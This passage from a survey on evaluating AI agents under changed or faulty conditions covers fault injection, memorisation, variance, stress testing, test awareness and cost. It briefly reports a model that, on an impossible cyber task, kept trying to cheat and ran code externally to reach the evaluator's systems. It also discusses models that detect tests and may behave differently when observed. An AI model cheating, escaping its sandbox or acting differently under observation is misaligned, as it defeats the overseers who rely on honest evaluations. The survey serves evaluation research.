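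The researchers then let the models retry the tasks they had failed. A short hint describing the fault raised scores by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Ten extra rounds of interaction without a hint raised them by only 3.5 to 11.5 points, and some of that gain is probably luck, since only failed tasks were retried. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5% with the hint and 53.5% with the extra rounds. Most of the failed tasks were therefore within the models' abilities. The models failed mainly because they had trouble working out what had gone wrong, and a shortage of steps explains little of the loss.

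A tight limit on tool calls or turns can stop an agent before it finishes adapting. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* allowed 15 tool calls per trial. Agents reached that limit in 23.2% of trials without a fault and in 31.7% of trials in which a tool rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it. That fault added 1.85 calls on average, and some of the agents that reached the limit may have been partway through a sound repair. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, the models that adapted best took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on changed tasks than on the originals, while the weakest took less than one extra turn. A limit just above the length of the original solution would therefore penalise the models that adapt better.

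Evaluators can also estimate difficulty separately. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) compares a statistical model's prediction of a task's difficulty with the difficulty implied by agents' results. If a task is unexpectedly hard, the task or its grader may be faulty. If it is unexpectedly easy, the agents may already be familiar with it. One SWE-bench Verified task, which the paper discusses as an example of contamination, was 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted. This modest difference could also result from an imperfect prediction.

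An agent may also recognise a fault but not know what to do about it. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) gave agents advice on recovering from tool errors in GitLab, a platform for software projects. The main experiment compared this advice with a neutral reminder three times. Success was 8.33 points lower with the advice in one comparison, the same in another and 1.06 points higher in the third, though missing outcomes leave the last two inconclusive. A revised version of the advice did better on a separate set of tasks, with at least 161 successes in 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback. The neutral message is a necessary control because any extra message might prompt an agent to look again. A lack of recovery skill is a likely cause of failure if good advice helps the agent succeed, but when advice doesn't help, the advice may be at fault.

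### What chance does to a pair of runs

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on both the original and the changed version of a task, and the outcomes are independent. One run of each version gives these probabilities:

| | Passes the changed version | Fails the changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the original | 49% | 21% |
| Fails the original | 21% | 9% |

In 21% of pairs, the agent passes the original task and fails the changed version even though the change made no difference. Among tasks that the agent passed the first time, it fails 30% of the changed versions.

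The agent also passes only the changed version in 21% of pairs, which indicates that the mismatches are due to chance. If the change had lowered the success rate to 30%, the agent would pass only the original in 49% of pairs and only the changed version in 9%. Evaluators should therefore count both kinds of mismatch.

Real agents can solve a task once and fail it the next time, even when the task hasn't changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs per task in each set-up. In one set-up, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% were solved in some attempts and failed in others.

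Turning off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words doesn't prevent this. Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens in two such runs on the same task, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

A fault can look harmful if evaluators ignore how much runs vary without one. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, an agent recovers if it ends in the same state as the same model's run without a fault. Two runs without any fault matched only 63.3% of the time, so the 59.6% recovery rate with a timeout does not mean that timeouts spoiled the other 40% of trials. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. With 24 tasks, the study could have missed small effects of the other faults.

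Repeating the pairs makes a real difference easier to see. For the 70% agent, the difference between the two success rates varies by chance with a standard deviation of 65 percentage points for one pair and about 14 for 20 pairs. Twenty pairs would usually reveal a fall from 70% to 30%, but not a fall of ten points.

More runs of one task do not make up for having few tasks, because those runs share the task's peculiarities. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example with five tasks and three runs per task for each of two configurations. It averages each configuration's three runs on a task, which leaves five differences rather than 15. One configuration appeared to lead, but the test statistic was 2.41, below the 2.776 required for statistical significance.

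Repeated runs also can't distinguish memorisation from difficulty. Suppose an evaluator considers three explanations equally likely at first:

- The agent memorised the original and fails the changed version 95% of the time.
- The agent has the skill, but the changed version is so hard that it also fails 95% of the time.
- The change made no difference, and the agent fails 30% of the time.

After one failure, the three explanations have probabilities of 43%, 43% and 14%. After five failures in a row, the third explanation's probability is close to zero, but the first two are still equally likely, at just under 50% each.

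### Did the agent see the evidence in time?

Suppose an agent asks an airline's system to change a reservation. The evaluator blocks the change but returns a message saying the change succeeded, and the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed. The agent may have ignored evidence that the change had failed, or it may have had no such evidence.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, developed a way to tell these cases apart, which they published in October. An observation counts as evidence against an injected falsehood only if it meets five conditions:

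- **Authority:** Its source is at least as authoritative as the source of the falsehood. The stored reservation qualifies.
- **Entity:** It concerns the same thing, so another reservation by the same customer would not do.
- **Scope:** It concerns the same state or request. The agent must read the reservation after the blocked change, and before any later change to the same details.
- **Independence:** The fault has not altered it to agree with the falsehood.
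- **Sufficiency:** Together with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, it is enough to contradict the falsehood.

Several observations can meet these conditions together, in which case the evidence is complete only after the last one. The researchers then compare the time when the evidence is complete with the time when the agent first uses the affected fact.

The study used 120 test cases built from simulated retail and airline customer service, 30 for each of four faults. Each case had to have a permitted series of actions that could reveal the falsehood before the agent used it. The five models tested were GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two DeepSeek models. Each model faced a fault only in tasks it had first solved without one. This produced 1,191 runs with an injected fault, and the main analysis uses each model's first run on each case.

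Two of the faults made the data contradict itself. One moved a return flight to before the outbound flight, and the other changed a payment's category but not its identifier. The agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs and on the wrong category in 89 of 150, so having the evidence in view was often not enough to stop them using the wrong value. A third fault changed an option on an ordered item, such as its colour, which the agent could check against the product record. In 91 runs with this fault, the evidence arrived before the agent first used the wrong option in 40, afterwards in 49, and not at all in 2.

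The fourth fault was the blocked reservation change. The counts for its 141 runs follow from the rates that He and colleagues give for each model:

| When the contrary evidence arrived | Runs | Runs that relied on the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first use | 57 | 17 |
| After the first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

Agents relied on the falsehood in 101 runs. They eventually saw evidence against it in 44 of those runs, but in only 17 did they see it before first using the false fact. An evaluator who described all 101 runs as cases of ignoring the evidence would be wrong about 84 of them. Agents saw the evidence in time in 57 runs, and avoided the mistake in 40 of those. This doesn't prove that seeing the evidence helped them avoid it, because the models that check their work may also be more careful in other ways.

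The agents were still partly at fault, since they could have checked in every case. But failing to check is different from failing to act on what a check shows. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both relied on the false message in every run. DeepSeek never read the reservation in a way that exposed the fault, while Terra usually did, but only after it had used the false information. Neither pattern proves memorisation, because an agent following a stored routine of requesting a change and then confirming it would behave just like one that trusts the airline's system.

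Small interface features also mattered. In a separate comparison, the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation back. Agents then read it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and never in time. They relied on the false message in all 115 runs, up from 76. Both conditions used the same models, so a difference in what the models had memorised cannot explain the change.

The final message can also be misleading. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer endorsed the falsehood at the end, but that revision didn't undo anything it had already done or told the customer.

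This kind of analysis is hard to automate. He and colleagues checked their measurements against human reviews of 120 runs. The best automated method they tested on all four faults was right in only 51% of cases about the exact step at which an agent first relied on the falsehood.

### The same error in a different place

An agent can also receive evidence in time but in a form it handles badly. In November 2026, Woo and colleagues tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their clearest comparison presents the same text, a note describing the failed call and a sentence of advice, in two formats. In one, the software deletes the failed call from the conversation and adds the text to the user's original request. In the other, it keeps the failed call and puts the text in a new message after it.

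When an error was impossible to fix, Llama 3.3 70B should have stopped. It did so in 2% of cases with the first format, 100% with the second, and 95% with the ordinary error message and no note. The first format therefore made the model continue in cases where it would usually have stopped without a note. Chance doesn't explain this, because the software always produced the same output from the same input.

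Most other models did about equally well with both formats. Without Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average difference was at most 0.2 points. But several of them performed differently depending on whether the advice appeared in the tool's reply or in the user's message. After a temporary error, Qwen3-8B correctly repeated the call in 8% of cases when the advice was in the tool's reply and in 100% when it was in the user's message. One of the two versions also restated the error and removed the failed call, so the position of the advice was not the only difference.

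The effect was less clear in realistic work. Woo and colleagues inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions. Keeping the failed call raised correct responses from 45.6% to 57.8% for Qwen3.6-27B, but the rise from 51.1% to 55.6% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could be due to chance. Their method had no measurable effect on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. They tested no frontier models, which may be less sensitive to format.

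An evaluator who used only one format might conclude that Llama 3.3 70B almost never stops when it should, or that it always does, even though the model had memorised the same material in both cases.

### Does success prove adaptation?

Success after a change does not prove adaptation either. An agent may bypass the change, although Singh and colleagues found that this was rare in their tests. It may also have a habit that happens to satisfy the grader.

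Woo and colleagues' results on the simplest level of ToolMaze illustrate such a habit. Without the researchers' added notes, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters passed 61.0% of runs without a fault, 2.7% with a temporary fault and 48.3% with a permanent one. Under a permanent fault, the grader passes an agent that reaches the broken tool and then calls no other tool. An agent that gives up at every error therefore passes, and the 2.7% pass rate under temporary faults suggests that these models often gave up. A test with only permanent faults would have made them look much more adaptable than they were.

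Luck can affect whether an agent succeeds after a fault. *Bench2Robust* (2026) points out that an agent retrying blindly looks robust if the fault happens to clear, while a reasonable response can fail if the fault persists. The paper's method therefore controls whether retrying can work, the agent must switch tools, or no route remains.

A high retry limit can also let an agent succeed without understanding the task. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) tested a procedure that guesses at random but never repeats a failed guess. With one limited view of the initial state, it solved 6.5% of tasks when allowed eight errors and every task when allowed 56.

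An agent can also succeed because it was trained on the same kinds of perturbation, which may explain part of Qwen3-8B's gain in Singh and colleagues' training experiments.

In some tests, an agent that has memorised the answers should still succeed after the change. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes one in which Claude uses experiments to explain what the parts of a language model do. To find out whether Claude was reasoning from the experiments or recalling known answers, the researchers shuffled the experimental results. If Claude's explanations stay accurate after the shuffling, it can't be getting them from the results.

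*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a similar idea for maths questions. A model that reasons should still be right when a question is paraphrased. When a small edit changes the question's meaning, a model that relies on memory may still give the old answer, which is much better evidence of memorisation than an arbitrary wrong one. The equivalent for an agent is repeating its original actions when they no longer make sense, like the robot gripper that closed at the recorded position with nothing there.

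### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result when the evaluator alters one more thing:

| Explanation for the failure | Comparison | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The changed task is harder | Tell the agent exactly what changed | It still fails |
| The agent never saw the evidence | Show it the evidence before it acts | It succeeds |
| It ran out of steps | Raise the limit without giving more information | It succeeds |
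| It lacks recovery skill | Compare recovery advice with a neutral reminder | The advice helps more |
| Chance | Repeat both versions, and compare the original with itself | The gap is no larger than between identical runs |
| It memorised the original | Make the same change to familiar and unfamiliar tasks | The score falls further on the familiar ones |

For tests in which conditions change during a long episode, the comparison also needs a branch in which nothing changes.

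Comparing familiar with unfamiliar tasks is the most direct test of memorisation. Both sets must be equally hard and undergo the same kinds of change. Suppose an agent solves 60% of unfamiliar tasks in their original form and 40% after the change, a fall of 20 points. Suppose it has also memorised solutions to 20% of the familiar tasks, with easy and hard tasks equally likely to be memorised. It then solves 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68% of the familiar tasks in their original form.

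The agent's score after the change depends on whether it abandons a memorised solution that no longer works. If it does, and uses its general skill instead, it scores 40%, a fall of 28 points. If it keeps repeating the solution, it scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, a fall of 36 points. Memorisation accounts for 8 points of the first fall and 16 of the second. The agent would have lost the other 20 points even if it had never seen any of the tasks.

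## When is a perturbation unrealistic?

Once evaluators know why an agent failed a changed task, they still have to ask whether anything like the change would happen outside the test. If it wouldn't, users may have no reason to care about the failure. But "unrealistic" can mean four different things, and not all are good reasons to drop a perturbation.

### Impossible, rare, mismatched or hopeless

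Some perturbations are unrealistic because they could not happen. If the courier's corridors rearrange themselves between two steps, the test measures a skill that no courier needs in a real building. Random joystick moves in an Atari game are less realistic than sticky actions, which resemble a player who reacts late. Evaluators can be too quick to call something impossible, though. An agent could see a stock count of minus three boxes, for example, if the warehouse's database is faulty.

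Other events are possible but very rare. Two airliners with working collision-avoidance systems hardly ever pass within 500 feet of each other, but aviation engineers put a lot of effort into that case.

A test can also combine events that would rarely occur together. Suppose two of an agent's tools run on the same server, which is down 10% of the time. Both tools then fail together 10% of the time, and one almost never fails alone. If a program instead breaks each tool independently 10% of the time, both fail only 1% of the time and one fails alone 18% of the time. The program therefore mostly tests single-tool failures, which users rarely meet.

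Independent draws also make the timing of failures unrealistic. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects tool calls at random, with a probability of up to 30%, to imitate network timeouts and service errors. At 30%, five calls in a row fail only 0.24% of the time, whereas a one-minute outage could easily stop all five. An agent that tries each call up to three times gets 97% of them through, so the test rewards retrying more than a real outage would.

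Finally, some changes leave even a competent agent no way to detect the problem or complete the task, such as a lost payment that still appears in the payment history. Real services sometimes fail this badly, but good and bad agents get the same score on such a test. Evaluators can also create an impossible task by accident. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) once misconfigured a cyber capability evaluation so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an external service to try to reach the institute's own systems. A deliberately impossible task can still be useful if stopping counts as success, as in ToolMaze.

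### Taking faults from bug reports

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by copying faults that have already happened. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (October 2026) did this for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool software and downloaded threads in which people had reported problems or proposed changes. After they removed duplicates, build problems and threads in other languages, 57,240 threads remained.

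GPT-4o sorted the threads by what had gone wrong and how long it lasted, and two researchers classified a sample of 117 by hand. Most threads described no failure. In 13,824, both the type and the duration of the failure were clear:

| What the tool did | Permanent | Intermittent | Temporary | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned an error message | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
| Returned a wrong answer | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
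| Never replied | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Replied in an invalid format | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Replied late | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Made a small mistake | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |

Permanent faults, which last until somebody fixes them, made up 91.3% of the total. Another 8.0% were intermittent, and 0.75% were brief and cleared up without help. Retrying works against most of the faults in AgentCE-Bench, but it would not work against the permanent faults counted here.

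However, these are shares of bug reports, which may differ a lot from shares of failed calls. Few people file a report about a connection that dropped for two seconds, and someone who receives a wrong answer may never notice. The researchers acknowledge this bias and describe their mixture as a stress test. The mixture also doesn't show how often tools fail overall.

### Did the larger model cope better?

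The researchers then injected faults in these proportions into 25 tasks. They tested two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B (roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters), in three agent programs. Each pairing of model and agent program attempted every task three times with faults, three times with the injection program running but changing nothing, and three times without the injection program, for 1,350 runs in total. GPT-4o mini scored the answers.

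Faults lowered the average task-completion score by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Runs that crashed or timed out counted as zero, but the score still fell by 57% among runs that finished both with and without faults.

The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. The paper's subtitle is "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", but an interval this wide is compatible with a large advantage for either model. The two also scored about the same without faults (8.37 for the larger and 8.13 for the smaller, on completed runs), so the extra size added little ability of any kind on these tasks. The result is even weaker evidence about frontier models, which are far more capable than either.

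The larger model finished fewer runs under faults, 91.1% compared with 95.6%. About half of that gap existed without faults, and the answers it finished scored slightly higher. The choice of agent program may matter more. LangChain's agents lost the fewest points, but they encountered only 2.3 faults per run on average, compared with 8.6 for the program that lost the most.

The proportions came from real incidents, but the way the faults struck was not drawn from them. The injection program drew a fault at the agent's first tool call, and if the fault was permanent, it affected every later call to every tool. When such a fault was an error message, as it usually was, the agent had no working tool left. In one such run, the agent said it couldn't search the map and offered to try something else. It scored zero on every measure. In another run, the larger model converted units from memory without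 calling a tool, so no fault could affect it, and it scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

Part of the 60% fall therefore comes from tasks that no agent could have completed with its tools. The agents still made avoidable mistakes, such as repeatedly calling a broken tool with slightly different inputs. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were intermittent or temporary, so the experiment shows almost nothing about how agents handle short failures.

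### One agent, two rankings

Frequencies from incident records can also change which agent comes first. The shares in this table are from the MCP study, and the success rates are invented:

| Fault | Share of reports | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 71.2% | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong answer | 13.7% | 30% | 60% |
| No reply | 8.2% | 50% | 70% |
| Invalid format | 4.0% | 60% | 80% |
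| Late reply | 1.5% | 80% | 80% |
| Small mistake | 1.4% | 20% | 50% |
| **Average, equal weights** | | **55%** | **68%** |
| **Average, weighted by share** | | **76%** | **69%** |

Agent A ranks second if every type of fault counts equally and first if common faults count more. Weighting them equally assumes that small mistakes are as common as error messages, but people report error messages about 50 times as often.

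The weighted ranking depends on how accurate the fault frequencies are. If the other five types keep their relative proportions, Agent B takes the lead once error messages make up less than about 55% of faults. The true share could well be that low if wrong answers often go unnoticed. Evaluators should therefore publish the success rate for each type of fault, so that users can weight the rates by how often each fault occurs in their own systems.

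### Asking for a plausibility rating

Incident records leave out anything that nobody has reported yet, including every fault in new software. Evaluators can instead have people or models rate how plausible a change is. Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 both to design their changes and to rate their plausibility, and it gave 72% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5.

Ratings are quick to collect, and a rater who knows the system may spot two events that would never coincide. But a fault that happens every week and one that happens once in ten years can both get a high rating, so ratings can't be used to weight perturbations by frequency. Raters may also be unreliable, which researchers can test by mixing recorded incidents and deliberately absurd events in with the proposed changes. If the raters don't score the recorded incidents well above the absurd events, their ratings of the proposed changes mean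 little.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars often have a statistical model of how pilots, pedestrians and sensors behave, which is better than a rating. Adaptive stress testing uses such a model to search for failures while penalising improbable disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that without the penalty, the search will find collisions that no driver could avoid. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into another car's lane at the last moment.

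If x_t is the disturbance at step t, s_t is the state of the simulation and T is the last step, the objective is to

maximise p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_(T−1) | s_(T−1)), subject to s_T being a failure.

A learning program plays the part of the adversary. It chooses the disturbances and receives a reward:

- At each step before the end, log p(x_t | s_t), which is lower for less likely disturbances.
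- At the end, a fixed bonus of zero or more if the system has failed.
- At the end, −d if it hasn't, where d measures how far it was from failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run scores highest. Suppose the courier fails if a lift breaks down (probability 1 in 100), or if a cleaning trolley and an open fire door together block its way (independent probabilities of 1 in 20 each). The lift failure scores log(1/100) = −4.6 and the combination scores log(1/400) = −6.0. The search therefore selects the lift failure, although the trolley and the fire door are each more common than a broken lift.

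Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They started from 100 encounters between two aircraft and used the search to choose how the pilots flew when no instruction was in force. In 18 of the encounters, the search found a way for the aircraft to come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so one aircraft began its climb from below the other.

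The search was designed to find near collisions, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In almost six million simulated encounters run without a search, another version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000. The search may also have missed near collisions in the other 82 encounters, so the result does not prove that those were safe.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This is true of each single path to failure, provided that the search found the most likely one, but the total risk can be much higher. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 other paths are almost as likely, the total is about 1%.

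The method is still in use, for example in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Applying it to software agents would be harder, because nobody has a good estimate of how often a given database returns old data, and there is no obvious way to measure how close an agent came to booking the wrong flight. Lee and colleagues also assume that disturbances are independent over time, so unless the simulation's state records that an outage is under way, the search will treat each failed call as a separate chance event.

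A variant of the method could help evaluators avoid tests that no system can pass. Lee and colleagues run two systems side by side and reward the search when the system under test fails but a baseline system does not. They designed this to find the weak points of a new version, but every failure it finds is also one that the baseline avoided.

### When a rare fault deserves a test

Frequency is a poor guide when some failures cost far more than others. Suppose one fault affects 1 task in 100 and costs 5 dollars each time an agent mishandles it, while another affects 1 task in 10,000 and costs 100,000 dollars. If the agent always mishandles both, the common fault costs an average of 5 cents per task and the rare one costs 10 dollars. If a company's agents perform a million tasks a day, they would encounter the rare fault about 100 times daily.

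If a change occurs in about one in 10,000 episodes, a test of 500 random episodes has only about a 5% chance of including it. Evaluators therefore have to inject the change deliberately and report how often the agent copes with it separately from any estimate of how often it occurs.

The relative harm of different mistakes can also reverse a ranking of agents. In the earlier example, Agent A handles error messages better than Agent B but wrong answers worse. Counting only those two types of fault, B becomes the better choice once mishandling a wrong answer does about three and a half times as much harm as mishandling an error message, a ratio easily reached when the wrong answer is a bank balance.

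Standard adaptive stress testing ignores differences in severity, since any failure earns the same bonus. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward to include severity as well as likelihood. However, an evaluator who can choose both numbers can justify almost any scenario by imagining a large enough disaster. The severity of a rare fault should count for much only if the fault has a plausible cause, such as a known weakness in the software.

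### Do odd events give the test away?

A model may also take a strange event as a sign that it is being tested. It might then check its work more carefully than usual and appear to adapt better than it would in real use. Or it might treat a broken tool as part of a puzzle and try things it would otherwise avoid.

Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was unusual. In early 2026, Anthropic distinguished between two kinds of clues that a model is being tested: those from the task, such as giving the model unusual authority, and those from the environment, such as users who behave implausibly or tools that give inconsistent responses. Its researchers regard environmental clues as generally avoidable. This is only partly true for fault injection, because an inconsistent tool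 response is often what the evaluator wants to test.

Impossible tasks seem particularly likely to make agents suspicious. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents given an impossible task often inferred that they were being tested, most commonly on whether they would make up a result.

Silent changes that leave a way forward seem to arouse much less suspicion. Ye searched the models' reasoning during the tool-switching experiment for references to a benchmark, test or experiment, and found none in 35,095 pieces of reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 37 in 44,240 from MiMo-V2.5. Those 37 came from 8 of 273 episodes, or about 3%. The share of episodes is a fairer measure because one suspicion can affect a whole episode. A keyword search will miss suspicions expressed in other words.

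An environment that looks artificial doesn't necessarily make models suspect a test either. *SayDo* (2026) gave models dangerous instructions, such as pouring bleach into acid, in conversation and while they controlled a simulated robot. In episodes with visible reasoning, models suspected an evaluation 19% of the time in single-turn conversations but only 6% of the time when controlling the robot. They rarely remarked that the robot's world was simulated, although its camera images were not photorealistic.

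Most of the suspicion in *SayDo* came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected an evaluation and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, but an especially obvious hazard could have caused both the suspicion and the caution.

A model may detect signs of a test without mentioning them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. At each model's best layer, a classifier given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt would correctly pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but this result doesn't show that the models use it.

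Suspecting a simulation is also different from suspecting a test. A model that thinks a website is fake may act more recklessly because it expects no real harm, while one that thinks it is being graded may behave better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) therefore measures the two separately. In a majority of samples, most of the models considered whether internet services were simulated, but all except GPT-6 Astra more often stated that the services were real. Agents can also mistake the real internet for a simulation. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites an incident in which agents did this and explained away the evidence that it was real.

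Making tests more realistic is hard, and it may not change the results. According to *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, edits to test scenarios made them only modestly more realistic, because deeper features of style and structure remained. Anthropic had more success when it gave the model that runs its audits real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The share of comparisons in which the test looked more realistic rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the tested models' cheating rate did not change significantly.

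None of these figures measures how much suspicion a particular fault causes. Evaluators could measure that by counting how often the agent mentions being tested, both in runs with the fault and in the matched control runs they already need. If the agent mentions testing more often when the fault is present, and those runs succeed more often than the rest, the fault is probably making the agent look more adaptable than it is.

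## What do randomised tests cost, and can they be repeated?

New configurations, matched controls and repeated runs all make a test longer. A fixed benchmark with 387 phone tasks needs 387 episodes to score a model once. D'Oro and colleagues plan 20 runs of each of DigiWorld's 387 scenarios, or 7,740 per model. They expect these to take a few hours if many copies of the phone run in parallel. They accept the longer test because a shorter one isn't useful if it doesn't measure what it is meant to measure.

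### Where the money goes

The price of an episode varies widely. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 episodes with nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per episode. At that price, 7,740 runs would cost about $14,000. But *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which analyses the same leaderboard, reports costs from $0.08 to $32 per task on SWE-bench Verified alone, depending on the model and the software around it. At those prices, the 7,740 runs would cost between about $600 and $250,000.

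The DigiWorld results seem to come from more runs than the budget suggests. D'Oro and colleagues calibrated their statistics on about 19,500 configurations in total across three models, apparently with three attempts at each, or roughly 19,500 runs per model.

Changed tasks can also cost more per run. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code of software projects without altering what it does, for example by renaming variables or adding code that never runs. They then asked agents to fix the same bugs in the original and rewritten versions. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0% to 22.9% more on the rewritten code, depending on the agent. Each agent needed 2,160 runs, because the researchers ran both versions of 54 tasks 20 times each.

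Building the generator is a separate expense. An evaluator pays for the apps and checks once, so the cost per model falls as more models are tested. If a generator costs $100,000 to build, it adds $10,000 per model when ten models are tested and $1,000 when a hundred are.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of tests for agents in the physical world, warns that published budgets may omit rejected candidates and abandoned runs. For example, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* reports 58 hours of agent time for its 1,350 runs, but that figure covers only the runs in the final results, which followed five rounds of testing.

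Somebody also has to find out why agents failed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 16, the agent had succeeded and the checker was wrong, and in another 7 the task was broken. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them.

Claude Opus 4.6 failed about 54% of the time on DigiWorld, so 7,740 runs would produce around 4,200 failures. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 700 hours. Checking a random sample takes less time. From theirs, Dong and colleagues estimated the share of wrong verdicts at 15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. But a sample doesn't locate the remaining broken tasks, and auditing only failures misses every run that wrongly passed.

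Reading transcripts can also reveal that a perturbation never took effect. Mahmud and colleagues found that when they planted too much decoy code, agents often noticed it and restored the original project. The researchers had to limit the number of decoys because a run on restored code does not test the agent on the rewritten version.

Evaluators can save money by testing agents on fewer tasks, but not much. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), question-and-answer benchmarks can shrink by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. Agent benchmarks shrink by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 when evaluators keep just the tasks that past agents solved 30–70% of the time. This filter is risky in a test of adaptation because it would remove tasks that every agent solves in their original form, which may be the best tasks for exposing memorised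 solutions.

### More configurations or more repeats?

Suppose an evaluator can afford 100 runs of one scenario. They could run 100 configurations once each, or ten configurations ten times each. If C is the number of configurations and R is the number of runs of each, then

variance of the average score = V_C / C + V_R / (C × R)

V_C measures how much the agent's true success rate varies between configurations, and V_R measures how much results vary by chance between runs of the same configuration. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one.

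For example, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time overall could have V_C = 0.15 and V_R = 0.06, because the two variances must add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

| Configurations | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 2 | 6.0 points |
| 20 | 5 | 9.0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 12.5 points |
| 1 | 100 | 38.8 points |

Mahmud and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total number of runs, one run per configuration always gives the best estimate of the average. The first term depends only on the number of configurations, C. The second depends only on the total number of runs, C × R, so it is the same in every row of the table. A run on a new configuration therefore reduces both kinds of uncertainty, while a repeat reduces only the second.

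An evaluator with a fixed set of questions doesn't have this option. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which question difficulty is evenly spread. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and only new questions reduce it.

Spreading runs across configurations matters less when the configurations hardly differ. In DigiWorld, the estimated spread between configurations is 5 points. For a scenario that an agent solves half the time, the standard error is then 11.2 points with 20 runs on 20 configurations and 12.2 points with 20 runs on a single configuration. Scenarios differ much more than configurations do, so an evaluator who has to cut DigiWorld's budget should reduce the runs per scenario before the number of scenarios.

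Some repeats are still useful. If every configuration runs only once, the evaluator cannot separate V_C from V_R, or tell a broken configuration from bad luck. Repeats also make sense when a new configuration takes a lot of time or money to set up, as with a physical robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes another way to save robot time, called AnyRank, which uses the results so far to determine whether more trials are needed. It ranks several robot controllers with up to 50% fewer trials than other statistically rigorous methods.

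### How wide should the error bars be?

The usual textbook interval for a success rate p after n runs is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If an agent succeeds in every run or fails in every run, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has zero width. After three successes in three runs, it would be from 100% to 100%, even though three runs can't prove that the agent never fails.

D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

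- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

The formula pulls the centre towards 50%, and does so more strongly when there are few runs:

| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
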